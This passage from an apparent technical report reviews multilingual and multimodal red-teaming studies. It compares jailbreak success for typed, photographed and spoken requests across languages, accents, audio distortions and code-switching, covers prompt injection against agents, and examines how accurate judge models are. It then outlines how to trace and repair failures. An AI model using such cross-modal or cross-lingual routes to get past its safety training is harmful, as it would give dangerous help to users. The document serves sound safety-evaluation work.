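| Language | GPT-4.1 mini: text | Picture | Llama 4 Scout: text | Picture | Qwen2-VL: text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
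| French | 1 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| German | 2 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Czech | 1 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 | 21 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 29 |
| Valencian | 1 | 32 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, switching from typed text to pictures of text raised the rate in English from 1% to 5%. The rate for typed Slovenian was 2%. For pictures of Slovenian text, adding the two changes predicts a rate of 2 + 5 − 1 = 6%, and multiplying the odds predicts about 10%. The measured rate was 21%, which makes *R* about 2.5.

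This estimate is rough because successful attacks were rare. A rate of 1% means about four successes in 420 attacks, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for *R* runs from 0.7 to 9, so this comparison alone can't rule out chance. Refusals are much more common, so they allow a more precise estimate. Pictures lowered GPT-4.1 mini's refusal rate from 87% to 81% in English and from 79% to 54% in Slovenian. Adding the separate effects of language and pictures predicts a rate of 73% for Slovenian with pictures, and multiplying their effects on the odds predicts 71%. The actual odds of a refusal were about half those implied by the 71% prediction, and the interval for this ratio (0.3 to 0.8) excludes 1.

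Pictures lowered the attack success rate against Llama 4 Scout from 11% to 4% in English but raised it from 5% to 22% in Slovenian. A developer that tested only in English would have concluded that pictures made the model safer. Adding the separate effects of Slovenian (−6 points) and pictures (−7 points) to the 11% English rate without pictures predicts −2% for the combination.

In 16 of the 18 pairs of a model and a language other than English, pictures raised the attack success rate by more percentage points than they did in English, or raised it where the English rate fell. The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout in German, where the rate stayed at 5%, and Qwen2-VL in Spanish, where it rose by one point, as in English. These comparisons are not independent, because all six for each model share one English baseline. Llama 4 Scout's unusually high rate in typed English therefore inflates six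 of them. But the effect of pictures also varied among its other languages, adding 15 points in Czech and 17 in Slovenian, compared with at most 4 in Spanish, French, German and Valencian.

Adding elements to an attack did not always make it more effective. Adding the jailbreak instruction to a picture lowered GPT-4.1 mini's attack success rate in six of the seven languages. In Valencian, for example, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. The instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's rate in six of the seven. Derner and Batistič suggest that the instruction may sometimes help a model detect the danger.

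All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, which may matter a lot. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with harmful words inside pictures working much better in English than in other scripts. Attack success rates were low in some low-resource languages, but the models did not refuse more often, which suggests that they had failed to understand the requests. If a model can read Slovenian in a picture but not Arabic, the interaction could go in opposite directions for the two languages.

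*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares US English with Mexican Spanish on four larger commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni), using 363 scenarios in text-only and multimodal versions. Nine native speakers per language rated every response, for a total of 52,272 ratings. Pixtral Large had been clearly the least safe of these models in Ford and colleagues' English tests, but Qwen Omni was less safe in Mexican Spanish. No single correction to the English rates could have predicted this change in ranking. However, different people rated the two languages, so some of the difference could come from their differing standards.

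### Harm in the picture or in the text

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100,440 pairs of text and pictures, grouped by where the harm lies. The pairs cover ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. In about half of them, the harm is in the picture and the typed question is fairly innocent. In the rest, the typed request is openly harmful and the picture is neutral, such as a request about fraud with a picture of an ordinary office.

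Shi and colleagues tested eleven small open models of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, then two larger open models and Google's Gemini 3. The table compares attack success rates (%) in English and Chinese, which they class as high-resource, with rates in the other eight languages. Results for small Qwen models of the same generation are averages.

| Model | Harm in picture: English and Chinese | Other eight | Harm in text: English and Chinese | Other eight |
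|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28.9 | 24.8 | 36.4 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.3 | 29.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 24.8 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B) | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B) | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 25.0 | 20.3 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
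| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.3 | 22.8 | 14.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 14.7 | 28.1 |

On average, the small models were 2.7 percentage points safer in the other eight languages when the picture carried the harm, but 3.8 points less safe when the text did. The three stronger models were 3.1 points safer and 12.2 points less safe, respectively. The interaction between language and the location of the harm, expressed as an odds ratio, was about 1.3 for the small models and 2.4 for the stronger ones. It was in the same direction in every one of the ten rows except Gemma 3's, where the safety advantage in the other languages was greater when the harm was in the text.

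Shi and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects. When the harm is in the picture, a model has to interpret the picture and relate it to the question. It does this best in English, so it has more chances to give real help with harmful requests in that language. In one Arabic example, a model misinterpreted both the picture and the question and gave a harmless answer. When the harm is in plain text, the model can usually interpret it in any of the ten languages, and weaker refusal training outside English matters more.

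If this is right, better understanding should remove the accidental protection. The small Qwen models fit this prediction. When the harm was in the picture, Qwen2-VL was 7.7 points safer in the other eight languages, Qwen2.5-VL was 0.4 points safer, and Qwen3-VL was 3.5 points less safe. But the larger Qwen3-VL 32B was 2.5 points safer in those languages, so the trend may not hold for bigger models.

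Results for individual languages also depended on whether the harm was in the picture or the text. For Qwen2-VL 7B, English was the least safe of the ten languages when the harm was in the picture (44.4%) and the second safest when it was in the text (60.5%). In Finnish, the rates were 36.1% and 77.2%. A tester who used results from one kind of request to decide which languages to concentrate on would have chosen the wrong languages for the other kind.

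The two halves of the benchmark use different requests, so some of the apparent interaction may come from that difference. Derner and Batistič's design is cleaner because they showed the same requests as text and as pictures.

### Spoken requests

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) made the same kind of comparison for speech in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They translated the 520 AdvBench requests into five languages and turned them into recordings with a speech generator. They tested five small open models from 2024 and early 2025, including two with language models of 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average attack success rates and the resulting values of *R*.

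| Language | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 2.0 | – |
| Portuguese | 6.1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| French | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Italian | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| German | 3.9 | 12.3 | 4.1 |

Speech barely changed the rate in English but tripled it in German. The German rate rose by 4 to 16 percentage points in each of the five models, so no single weak model explains the result. However, the German recordings all came from the same speech generator, whose voices could be part of the cause.

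*RedVox* (2026) formally tested for interaction, using a statistical model that allows for differences between requests and between speakers. For spoken Italian, it estimated an odds ratio of 1.8, close to the 2.0 in Roh and colleagues' data. The ratios for Italian were smaller in the noise and silence conditions, at 1.3 to 1.4. The effect of sound also depended on the model. Moving from text to sound generally raised the odds of an unsafe answer more in open models than in OpenAI's GPT-realtime2, but not significantly more in Google's Gemini models than in GPT-realtime2.

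Roh and colleagues also tested accents. Attacks spoken in English with an Australian, Kenyan, Nigerian, Filipino, Singaporean or South African accent succeeded 2.1% to 3.2% of the time, about as often as those in American English. OpenAI likewise found that accents made little difference to GPT-4o's refusals. When voices built for other languages read the English requests, success rates ranged from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese one. These higher rates are weak evidence about real speakers, because the voices may sound odd in ways that a person with the same accent would not.

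Sound quality mattered more in some languages than in others. Adding an echo raised the average rate from 2.0% to 2.5% in English and from 12.3% to 28.5% in German, although a separate speech recogniser still transcribed most of the words correctly in both languages. An insurer that tested echoes only in English, and German only with clean recordings, would have missed the German increase.

Strong reverberation shows why the method of prediction matters. It raised the rate from 2.0% to 17.6% in English and from 12.3% to 41.6% in German. The increase was larger in German when measured in percentage points (29 compared with 16), but larger in English when measured in odds, which grew about tenfold in English and fivefold in German. An insurer that cares about the number of harmed customers should look at the percentage points.

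### Two languages in one spoken sentence

Languages can also interact with each other. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested code-switching with 100 harmful requests as recorded speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of these languages. The nine models tested date from 2024 to 2026 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with up to about 30 billion parameters.

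The average attack success rate was 16.4% for requests in one language, 17.0% for mixes of English with another language and 20.9% for mixes without English. This comparison exaggerates the effect of mixing, because English is one of the five single languages and was usually the safest. But the average for the other four languages can be at most 1.25 times the average for all five, which would happen if no English request had succeeded. For six of the nine models, the rate for mixes without English was above this limit, so the mixing itself made a difference. The rate was 16.8% for GPT-4o, against a limit of 8.5%, and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a limit of 3.4%.

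Misunderstanding does not explain the increase. When given harmless requests in the same form, the models carried out 70.9% of those in one language but only 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Poorer understanding alone should have lowered the attack success rate too. The rate did fall for one model, SALMoNN, from 24.8% to 10.7%, but SALMoNN could barely transcribe speech in any of the five languages.

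Ceccatelli and colleagues did not test the same mixes in writing, so their results do not show whether speech makes code-switching more dangerous. They do suggest that mixes without English deserve more attention. A customer who describes an accident in Korean and names the car parts in English may pose little extra risk, but 55 of the insurer's 66 language pairs do not include English.

### Harms that exist only in combination

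The studies so far use requests that are harmful in any form and test whether the model still refuses them. Other harms arise only from a particular combination of text, picture and place. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, announced a dataset of such cases in March 2026. In one example, a user in a shop photographs a bottle of coloured liquid and asks whether they can drink it. The right answer depends on whether the bottle contains cleaning fluid, a local drink or a syrup that needs diluting.

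*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the dataset, which has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, in eight languages including local English. Regional teams paired short questions such as "Should I gift this?" with pictures, so that neither part was harmful alone. If the picture shows a clock, a model should warn a user with a Chinese colleague that the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. If a user asks about packing an e-cigarette, the answer should reflect that bringing one into Singapore is illegal. Failing to warn about the clock would cause offence, while missing the e-cigarette ban could put the user in legal trouble, so Parrish and colleagues score cultural appropriateness and safety separately.

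The right answer can depend on the country as well as the language. Tamil prompts appear in both the Indian and the Singaporean sets, but fewer than 1% of the combinations of text and picture in the whole dataset appear in more than one set. Passing the Indian set in Tamil is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the Singaporean one. The insurer faces the same problem when a customer photographs a leaking gas boiler and asks, "Can I fix this myself?", because the law on gas repairs differs between countries.

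Parrish and colleagues tested three unnamed open models, with 10 to 20 billion, 20 to 100 billion and over 100 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (least safe), the smallest model scored 0.24 on Singapore's prompts in English, 0.19 in Malay and 0.64 in Tamil. The largest scored 0.20, 0.03 and 0.14. Translating the same prompts into Tamil therefore made the smallest model less safe and the largest safer.

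These scores are preliminary. Judging by their decimals, most appear to be based on only about 20 to 30 responses, and the automatic grader missed about two thirds of the violations that people found in the safer models' answers. The dataset also has no matched prompts that differ only in place. The dataset is better evidence that such combined harms exist than of how often they occur.

### How often interaction occurs and how large it is

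Every study here that compared languages across input types found some interaction, but not in every model or language. With English text as the baseline, *R* ranged from 1.2 to 4.1 across the five languages in Roh and colleagues' speech tests. In Derner and Batistič's picture tests, the median *R* across the 18 model-language pairs was about 3, although rates near zero make the highest values unreliable. Shi and colleagues' ratios of 1.3 and 2.4 compare harm in text with harm in pictures, so they measure something slightly different from *R*.

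A ratio between 2 and 3 is therefore a reasonable working figure for the languages and models in these studies. It would raise a predicted attack success rate of 1% to 2% or 3%, and a predicted 10% to between 18% and 25%. That increase is enough to make a model fail a safety target that its separate test results seemed to meet, but it is usually smaller than the difference between models. When the harm was in the text, for example, attack success rates in Shi and colleagues' eight other languages ranged from 23% to 70%.

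The insurer can't double or triple its predictions just to be safe. Interaction sometimes made a combination safer, and its direction changed with the script, the model and the part of the message that carried the harm. Most of the models were small or are now at least a year old, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. Gemini 3 showed a clear interaction between language and the location of the harm, while *RedVox* found no significant extra effect of sound in Gemini models.

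These results support premise 3, but they don't mean the insurer has to run its full grid. The pairwise design can already detect a general weakness in spoken German or photographed Slovenian. It would probably miss the effect of an echo on spoken German, unless the insurer added sound quality as another factor.

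## Checking the graders and the test material

Comparing typed English with photographed Slovenian only works if the grader is equally accurate on both. If it isn't, testers may find a gap between languages that comes entirely from the grading, or miss a real one. They also have to check the test material, because a mistranslated prompt doesn't test the same thing as the English original. For new input types, they have to check the pictures and recordings too, and whether the grader can interpret them.

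### How a grader can create a gap

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives harmful answers 2% of the time in both Malay and Thai. The judge model catches 90% of them in both languages, but it also flags some safe answers by mistake: 3% in Malay and 7% in Thai. The insurer would measure these failure rates:

Malay: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

Thai: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.7%

The judge's errors alone make the assistant seem almost twice as unsafe in Thai. They also make the measured rates of harmful answers far too high in both languages. There are 49 safe answers for every harmful one, so if the judge wrongly flags even a small share of the safe answers, these outnumber the real failures.

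A correction from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, removes this error if the tester knows how accurate the judge is. Let *t* be the true failure rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then *m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For Thai, the formula gives (0.0866 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07) = 0.02, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. The formula requires *s* to be greater than *f*, which means the judge has to do better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

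The insurer has to estimate *s* and *f* separately for each language, using answers that people have graded. If it used the Malay value of *f* for Thai, it would get a corrected rate of 6.5%. Even the right value is hard to measure precisely. If people grade 500 Thai answers as safe and the judge flags 35 of them, *f* could plausibly be from 5% to 9.6%, and the corrected failure rate from zero to about 4%. Estimating *f* to within half a percentage point would take about 10,000 graded answers. The correction is therefore least useful when failures are rare, which is when the insurer most needs it.

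Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, 300 tests with nothing flagged show that the failure rate is below 2% rather than 1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case among agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no failures in one batch, but it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a judge's score of 0% can't set an upper bound on the true rate unless people have also graded some of the conversations.

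### Ten languages, two models and one judge

The ten-language government exercise mentioned earlier directly compared a judge model with people. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the exercise (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Its main aim was to build a shared and better way of testing models in many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

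The institutes tested two open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The full test set had 699 prompts per language in five harm categories: jailbreaking (251), privacy (148), intellectual property (100), violent crime (100) and non-violent crime (100). Some languages got only part of it. For example, Farsi had 248 prompts and Cantonese had 148, and neither had the jailbreaking prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the same two things, and their verdicts determined the safety results.

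On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. In every other language, both models stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results, though they were usually slightly less safe. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. For 127 jailbreak prompts, the outcome differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. On privacy, by contrast, English results were about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% for the other.

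The table shows how often the judge and the human annotators disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5 or less |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Japanese | 18.9 |

The order does not follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The prompts may partly explain the order. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included them, and the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks.

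The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. It also made more obvious mistakes. In one French test, a model wrote that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". That was the actual password, yet the judge marked the secret as kept.

Japan's results for 400 prompts show that the judge's errors can all go in one direction. People found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other, of which the judge flagged 41 and 11. It never flagged an answer that people had accepted. The two models' failure rates were therefore 10.3% and 2.8% according to the judge, but 20.3% and 7.5% according to people. These errors made both models look safer than they were, whereas the grading errors in the Thai example made the assistant look less safe.

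The judge caught 51% of the failures from one model and 37% from the other, though with so few failures the difference could be chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that measuring a judge's accuracy on one model and reusing it for another assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. Here, correcting the second model's failure rate with the first model's 51% would give 5.4% instead of 7.5%.

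Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative and state several limitations. They tested only two models, with a single run per language. Public benchmarks can't cover every kind of harm, and some translations were poor. The jailbreaking tests put the system's instructions and the user's request into one message, which made it less clear which the model should follow. Most languages had few annotators, sometimes only one. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly about some answers, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the disagreement rates could be too low.

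### Mistranslated prompts and unreadable answers

Small translation errors can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt in the exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. If a model refused the English prompt but answered the Malay one, that would be weak evidence about safety transfer. The Telugu translators worked from English translations of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

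A correctly translated prompt can also fail to test what it should. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would reproduce copyrighted text, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotator assessed answers under Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright has expired.

Models did not always answer in the language of the prompt. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. A result for Telugu may therefore partly reflect how safe the model is when it writes English.

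A useless answer can look safe, as in the Yoruba tests. The Telugu annotator marked many answers as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *IndicSafeEval* that lower attack success rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect short or incoherent answers rather than better safety. Separate labels for irrelevant and incoherent answers would avoid this confusion.

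Checking translations takes work even when native speakers write them. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) contains 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, all translated by native speakers. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28, or 3.9%. If the unchecked translations had errors at the same rate, about 200 of them would be faulty.

Mondal and colleagues used Google Translate for 7,200 prompts instead. On a sample of 210 prompts, a program scored how similar the English and translated versions were in meaning, with averages of 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1. They also had people assess some of the translations, which matters because an average similarity score could easily miss a change like "forge" to "copy" that leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

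### The follow-up exercise on agents

The same network of institutes then tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). This time the institutes used two judge models instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay, leaving nine languages with 156 tasks each. Annotators also recorded whether each answer was coherent, free of invented content and in the right language.

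Agents passed by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in something they read, or completing a harmless task safely. Depending on the language, one agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the first exercise, but they measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail if it wasn't capable of doing a harmless task.

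Translation was harder too, because the software tools had to match the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. On leaks of sensitive information, one agent seemed 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agent was just worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and expects agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

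The larger judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The smaller judge's developer lists only English as a supported language. The table shows the disagreement (%) in four languages.

| Language | Fraud: larger judge | Smaller judge | Sensitive information: larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
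| Korean | 9 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| Hindi | 27 | 44 | 25 | 52 |
| Kiswahili | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |

Disagreement was higher than in the first exercise, probably because a judge has to follow every step an agent takes. Hiding the judges' verdicts from the annotators may also explain some of the increase.

The judges also made large errors in English. In Japan's analysis, one judge passed 66% of an agent's responses to malicious tasks in English, while people passed 49%. For harmless tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, the judge passed 26% and people passed 66%. These errors go in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel out in an overall pass rate. The insurer therefore has to check its judge separately for each kind of task, and can't assume the judge is accurate in English.

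### How closely judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If two graders each label 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here, *a* is the share of answers on which the graders agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the two graders agreed on 93% of the answers, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.61.

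Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label 60,000 answers from ten models as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them. Agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Agreement among the annotators was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

This is good evidence for the judge, but it also shows how hard the task is. If everyone used the four labels in the same proportions as GPT-4o did overall, a kappa of 0.64 means the judge matched the human label about 76% of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, because the definition of "safe" included appropriate refusals and so overlapped with "refusal". Others matter more. In a separate check of 400 answers, GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless answers unsafe. If it labelled the same share of these answers unsafe as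 it did overall (18.7%), it caught only about two thirds of the unsafe ones.

Grading errors also affect the benchmark's most striking result, that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. If a model behaved identically in every language and the judge gave the right label 76% of the time, with independent errors, all 12 labels would be right only 0.76¹² ≈ 4% of the time. Real errors cluster in borderline answers, so a consistent model would score higher than 4%. Still, readers can't tell from the 12.8% figure how much of the inconsistency comes from the models.

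Judges did better in other results. In the first government exercise, the judge and the French annotators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of cases. They disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three prompt sets, so the 8.3% in the earlier table may largely reflect refusals. Disagreement was also low in Kiswahili and Malay, which have much less text available than French. In the agent exercise, the French and Korean teams found about as much disagreement in their own languages as in English. A judge can therefore work well outside English, but testers can't predict in which languages from the amount of available text alone.

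### Judges that nobody has checked

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey published in July, examined how language researchers use judge models. It searched a large archive of conference and journal papers and found 650 that mentioned such judges. Of these, 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three of the 33 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two checked only whether it was consistent, and eight did not check it at all, including three of the four papers on safety or toxicity.

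Even the papers that checked their judges did not always do so in every relevant language. One built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another study in the survey used judges in 25 languages and measured their consistency with a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. The average was only about 0.3, and larger models and multilingual training did not directly improve consistency.

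The paper makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language in which it will be used.
- Have people grade at least a small part of the data, report statistical confidence, and document who the graders are.
- Use other measures where they work as well or better.
- Check cultural and subject knowledge separately from language skills.

For the insurer, the third could mean using a simple program to compare claim amounts. The fourth matters because a judge that handles Korean well may still get Korean insurance law wrong.

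### How much native speakers still have to grade

People don't have to grade every answer, but grading a small random sample is often not enough. It is better to have native speakers review every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Reviewing the flagged answers removes false alarms, and reviewing the sample gives an estimate of how many failures the judge misses.

In the insurer's pairwise design, each language has 3,000 answers. At the error rates from the Thai example, the judge would flag about 260 of them, including 54 real failures, and miss another six failures. Reviewing the 260 and a sample of 300 passed answers would take about 19 hours at two minutes each. In Malay, where the judge flags fewer safe answers, it would take about 15 hours. The earlier plan to check 5% of the grades allowed five hours per language, so the work would roughly triple or quadruple.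 Native speakers would still grade less than a fifth of the answers.

If the sample of 300 contained no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on missed failures of about 1% of the passed answers, or 27 in Thai. The sample would also expose a weak judge. In Japan's results, 11% of the answers that the judge passed for one model were unacceptable, and at that rate a sample of 300 would contain about 33 unacceptable answers. The insurer could then try another judge or have people grade all the answers in that language.

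The reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts, and two people should grade some of the same answers, so that the insurer can tell a bad judge from an unclear definition of harm. The sample also has to include every input type. A judge that grades typed Thai well may misread a photo of a Thai repair bill, and then it could not detect that the assistant had misread it too.

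## Finding the cause of a failure and fixing it

Red-teaming can show that the insurer's assistant gave a harmful answer to a spoken request in Malay, but not which part of the assistant needs repair. The speech encoder may have garbled the request, the language model may be poor at refusing harmful requests in Malay, or a filter may have missed the answer. Each cause needs a different repair, and a developer who guesses wrong can spend weeks on a change that doesn't fix the failure. Developers therefore need separate tests to find the cause of a failure.

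### Tracing a spoken Malay request

Suppose a customer asks aloud in Malay how to pass off old damage as part of a new accident, and the assistant explains how. A Malay speaker first confirms that the answer is harmful. The tester then plays the same recording many times to find out how often the assistant fails.

That rate determines how many runs each later step needs. If the assistant fails 30% of the time, nine runs in a row would all be safe by chance only 0.7⁹ ≈ 4% of the time. A tester who changes one thing and then sees nine safe answers can therefore be fairly confident that the change mattered. If the assistant fails 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 safe answers for similar confidence, so rare failures are harder to trace as well as to find.

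Next, the Malay speaker transcribes the recording, and the tester types the transcript into the assistant. If the typed request also gets a harmful answer, the failure doesn't depend on speech. The transcript has to be exact. If it contains an error, the assistant might give a safe answer to a different question, and the tester would wrongly blame the speech encoder. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found that one wrong character in a Korean transcript can change what the speaker is asking.

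The tester then translates the request into English and tries it both typed and spoken. Together, the three new versions narrow down the cause:

| Typed Malay | Spoken English | Typed English | Likely cause of the spoken Malay failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Safe | Refusals don't extend to Malay |
| Safe | Harmful | Safe | Refusals don't extend to speech |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Poor encoding of Malay speech, or another interaction |
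| Harmful | Harmful | Safe | Separate weaknesses in Malay and in speech |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | The model doesn't refuse this request in any form |

The last step is to run the model with and without its guardrails, in line with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test the model and the finished product separately. If only the finished product gives the harmful answer, the cause is something the product adds, such as its instructions to the model. If the bare model gives it too, both the model and the filter have failed. The tester can then give the filter the exact Malay transcript and its English translation. If the filter flags only the English version, it doesn't cover Malay well enough. If it flags the exact Malay transcript but missed the automatic one it received in the product, the transcription needs to be improved.

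A system with more components has more possible causes of failure. A typed English chatbot with one filter has two components, so the fault lies in the model, the filter or both. A voice assistant might have a speech encoder, a language model, a transcriber, a translator and a filter. Any combination of these could be at fault, which makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possibilities. Testers can check each component by replacing its input with a correct version prepared by a person, so they don't need 31 experiments. But for this request, most of those replacements require a Malay speaker.

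### Where spoken requests go wrong

When a speech model makes a mistake, the cause is often its language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe the recording first. Both systems in a pair used the same language model, so that any difference between them would come from how they handled speech. When the speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so better speech recognition would not have helped. But when the systems had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, 66% of their shared errors involved a faulty transcript, since a single missing "not" can reverse the meaning.

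Billa's tasks were harmless, but refusals also seem to depend heavily on the language model. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model was to open its answer with words such as "I cannot" than with words such as "Sure". They then removed the internal pattern that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, one location in the model at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it from a middle layer of the language model lowered the score from 6.85 to −0.25, where a negative score means the model is more likely to answer than refuse. Removing the corresponding pattern where speech enters the language model changed the score by only 0.01. In all five models tested, removal had the largest effects inside the language model.

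The size of this effect is uncertain, because the harmful and harmless requests also differed in style. When Foo and Lee used more naturally worded harmless requests, the effect fell from 7.1 to 1.8. A lower score also did not always lead to a harmful answer. The same kind of change turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

Some models handle speech more safely than text. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text. A developer who modifies the speech encoder without first running the transcript test may be fixing the wrong part.

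### More safety training

If the language model is at fault, the obvious repair is to train it on more examples of safe answers. Pan and colleagues tried this on MiniCPM-o 2.6, the small open model that became much less safe when typed text came with a picture or speech. They used four sets of examples, two with only text and two with text and pictures. They also tried three methods that need no training and intervene while the model is answering. One of them, ECSO, checks the draft answer and, if it seems harmful, replaces the picture with a written description. The table shows conditional attack success rates (%) and scores on a test of general ability (higher is better).

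| Repair | Text | Text and picture | Text and speech | All three | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| ECSO | 15.6 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 44.3 |
| CoCA | 7.2 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| ShiftDC | 15.6 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
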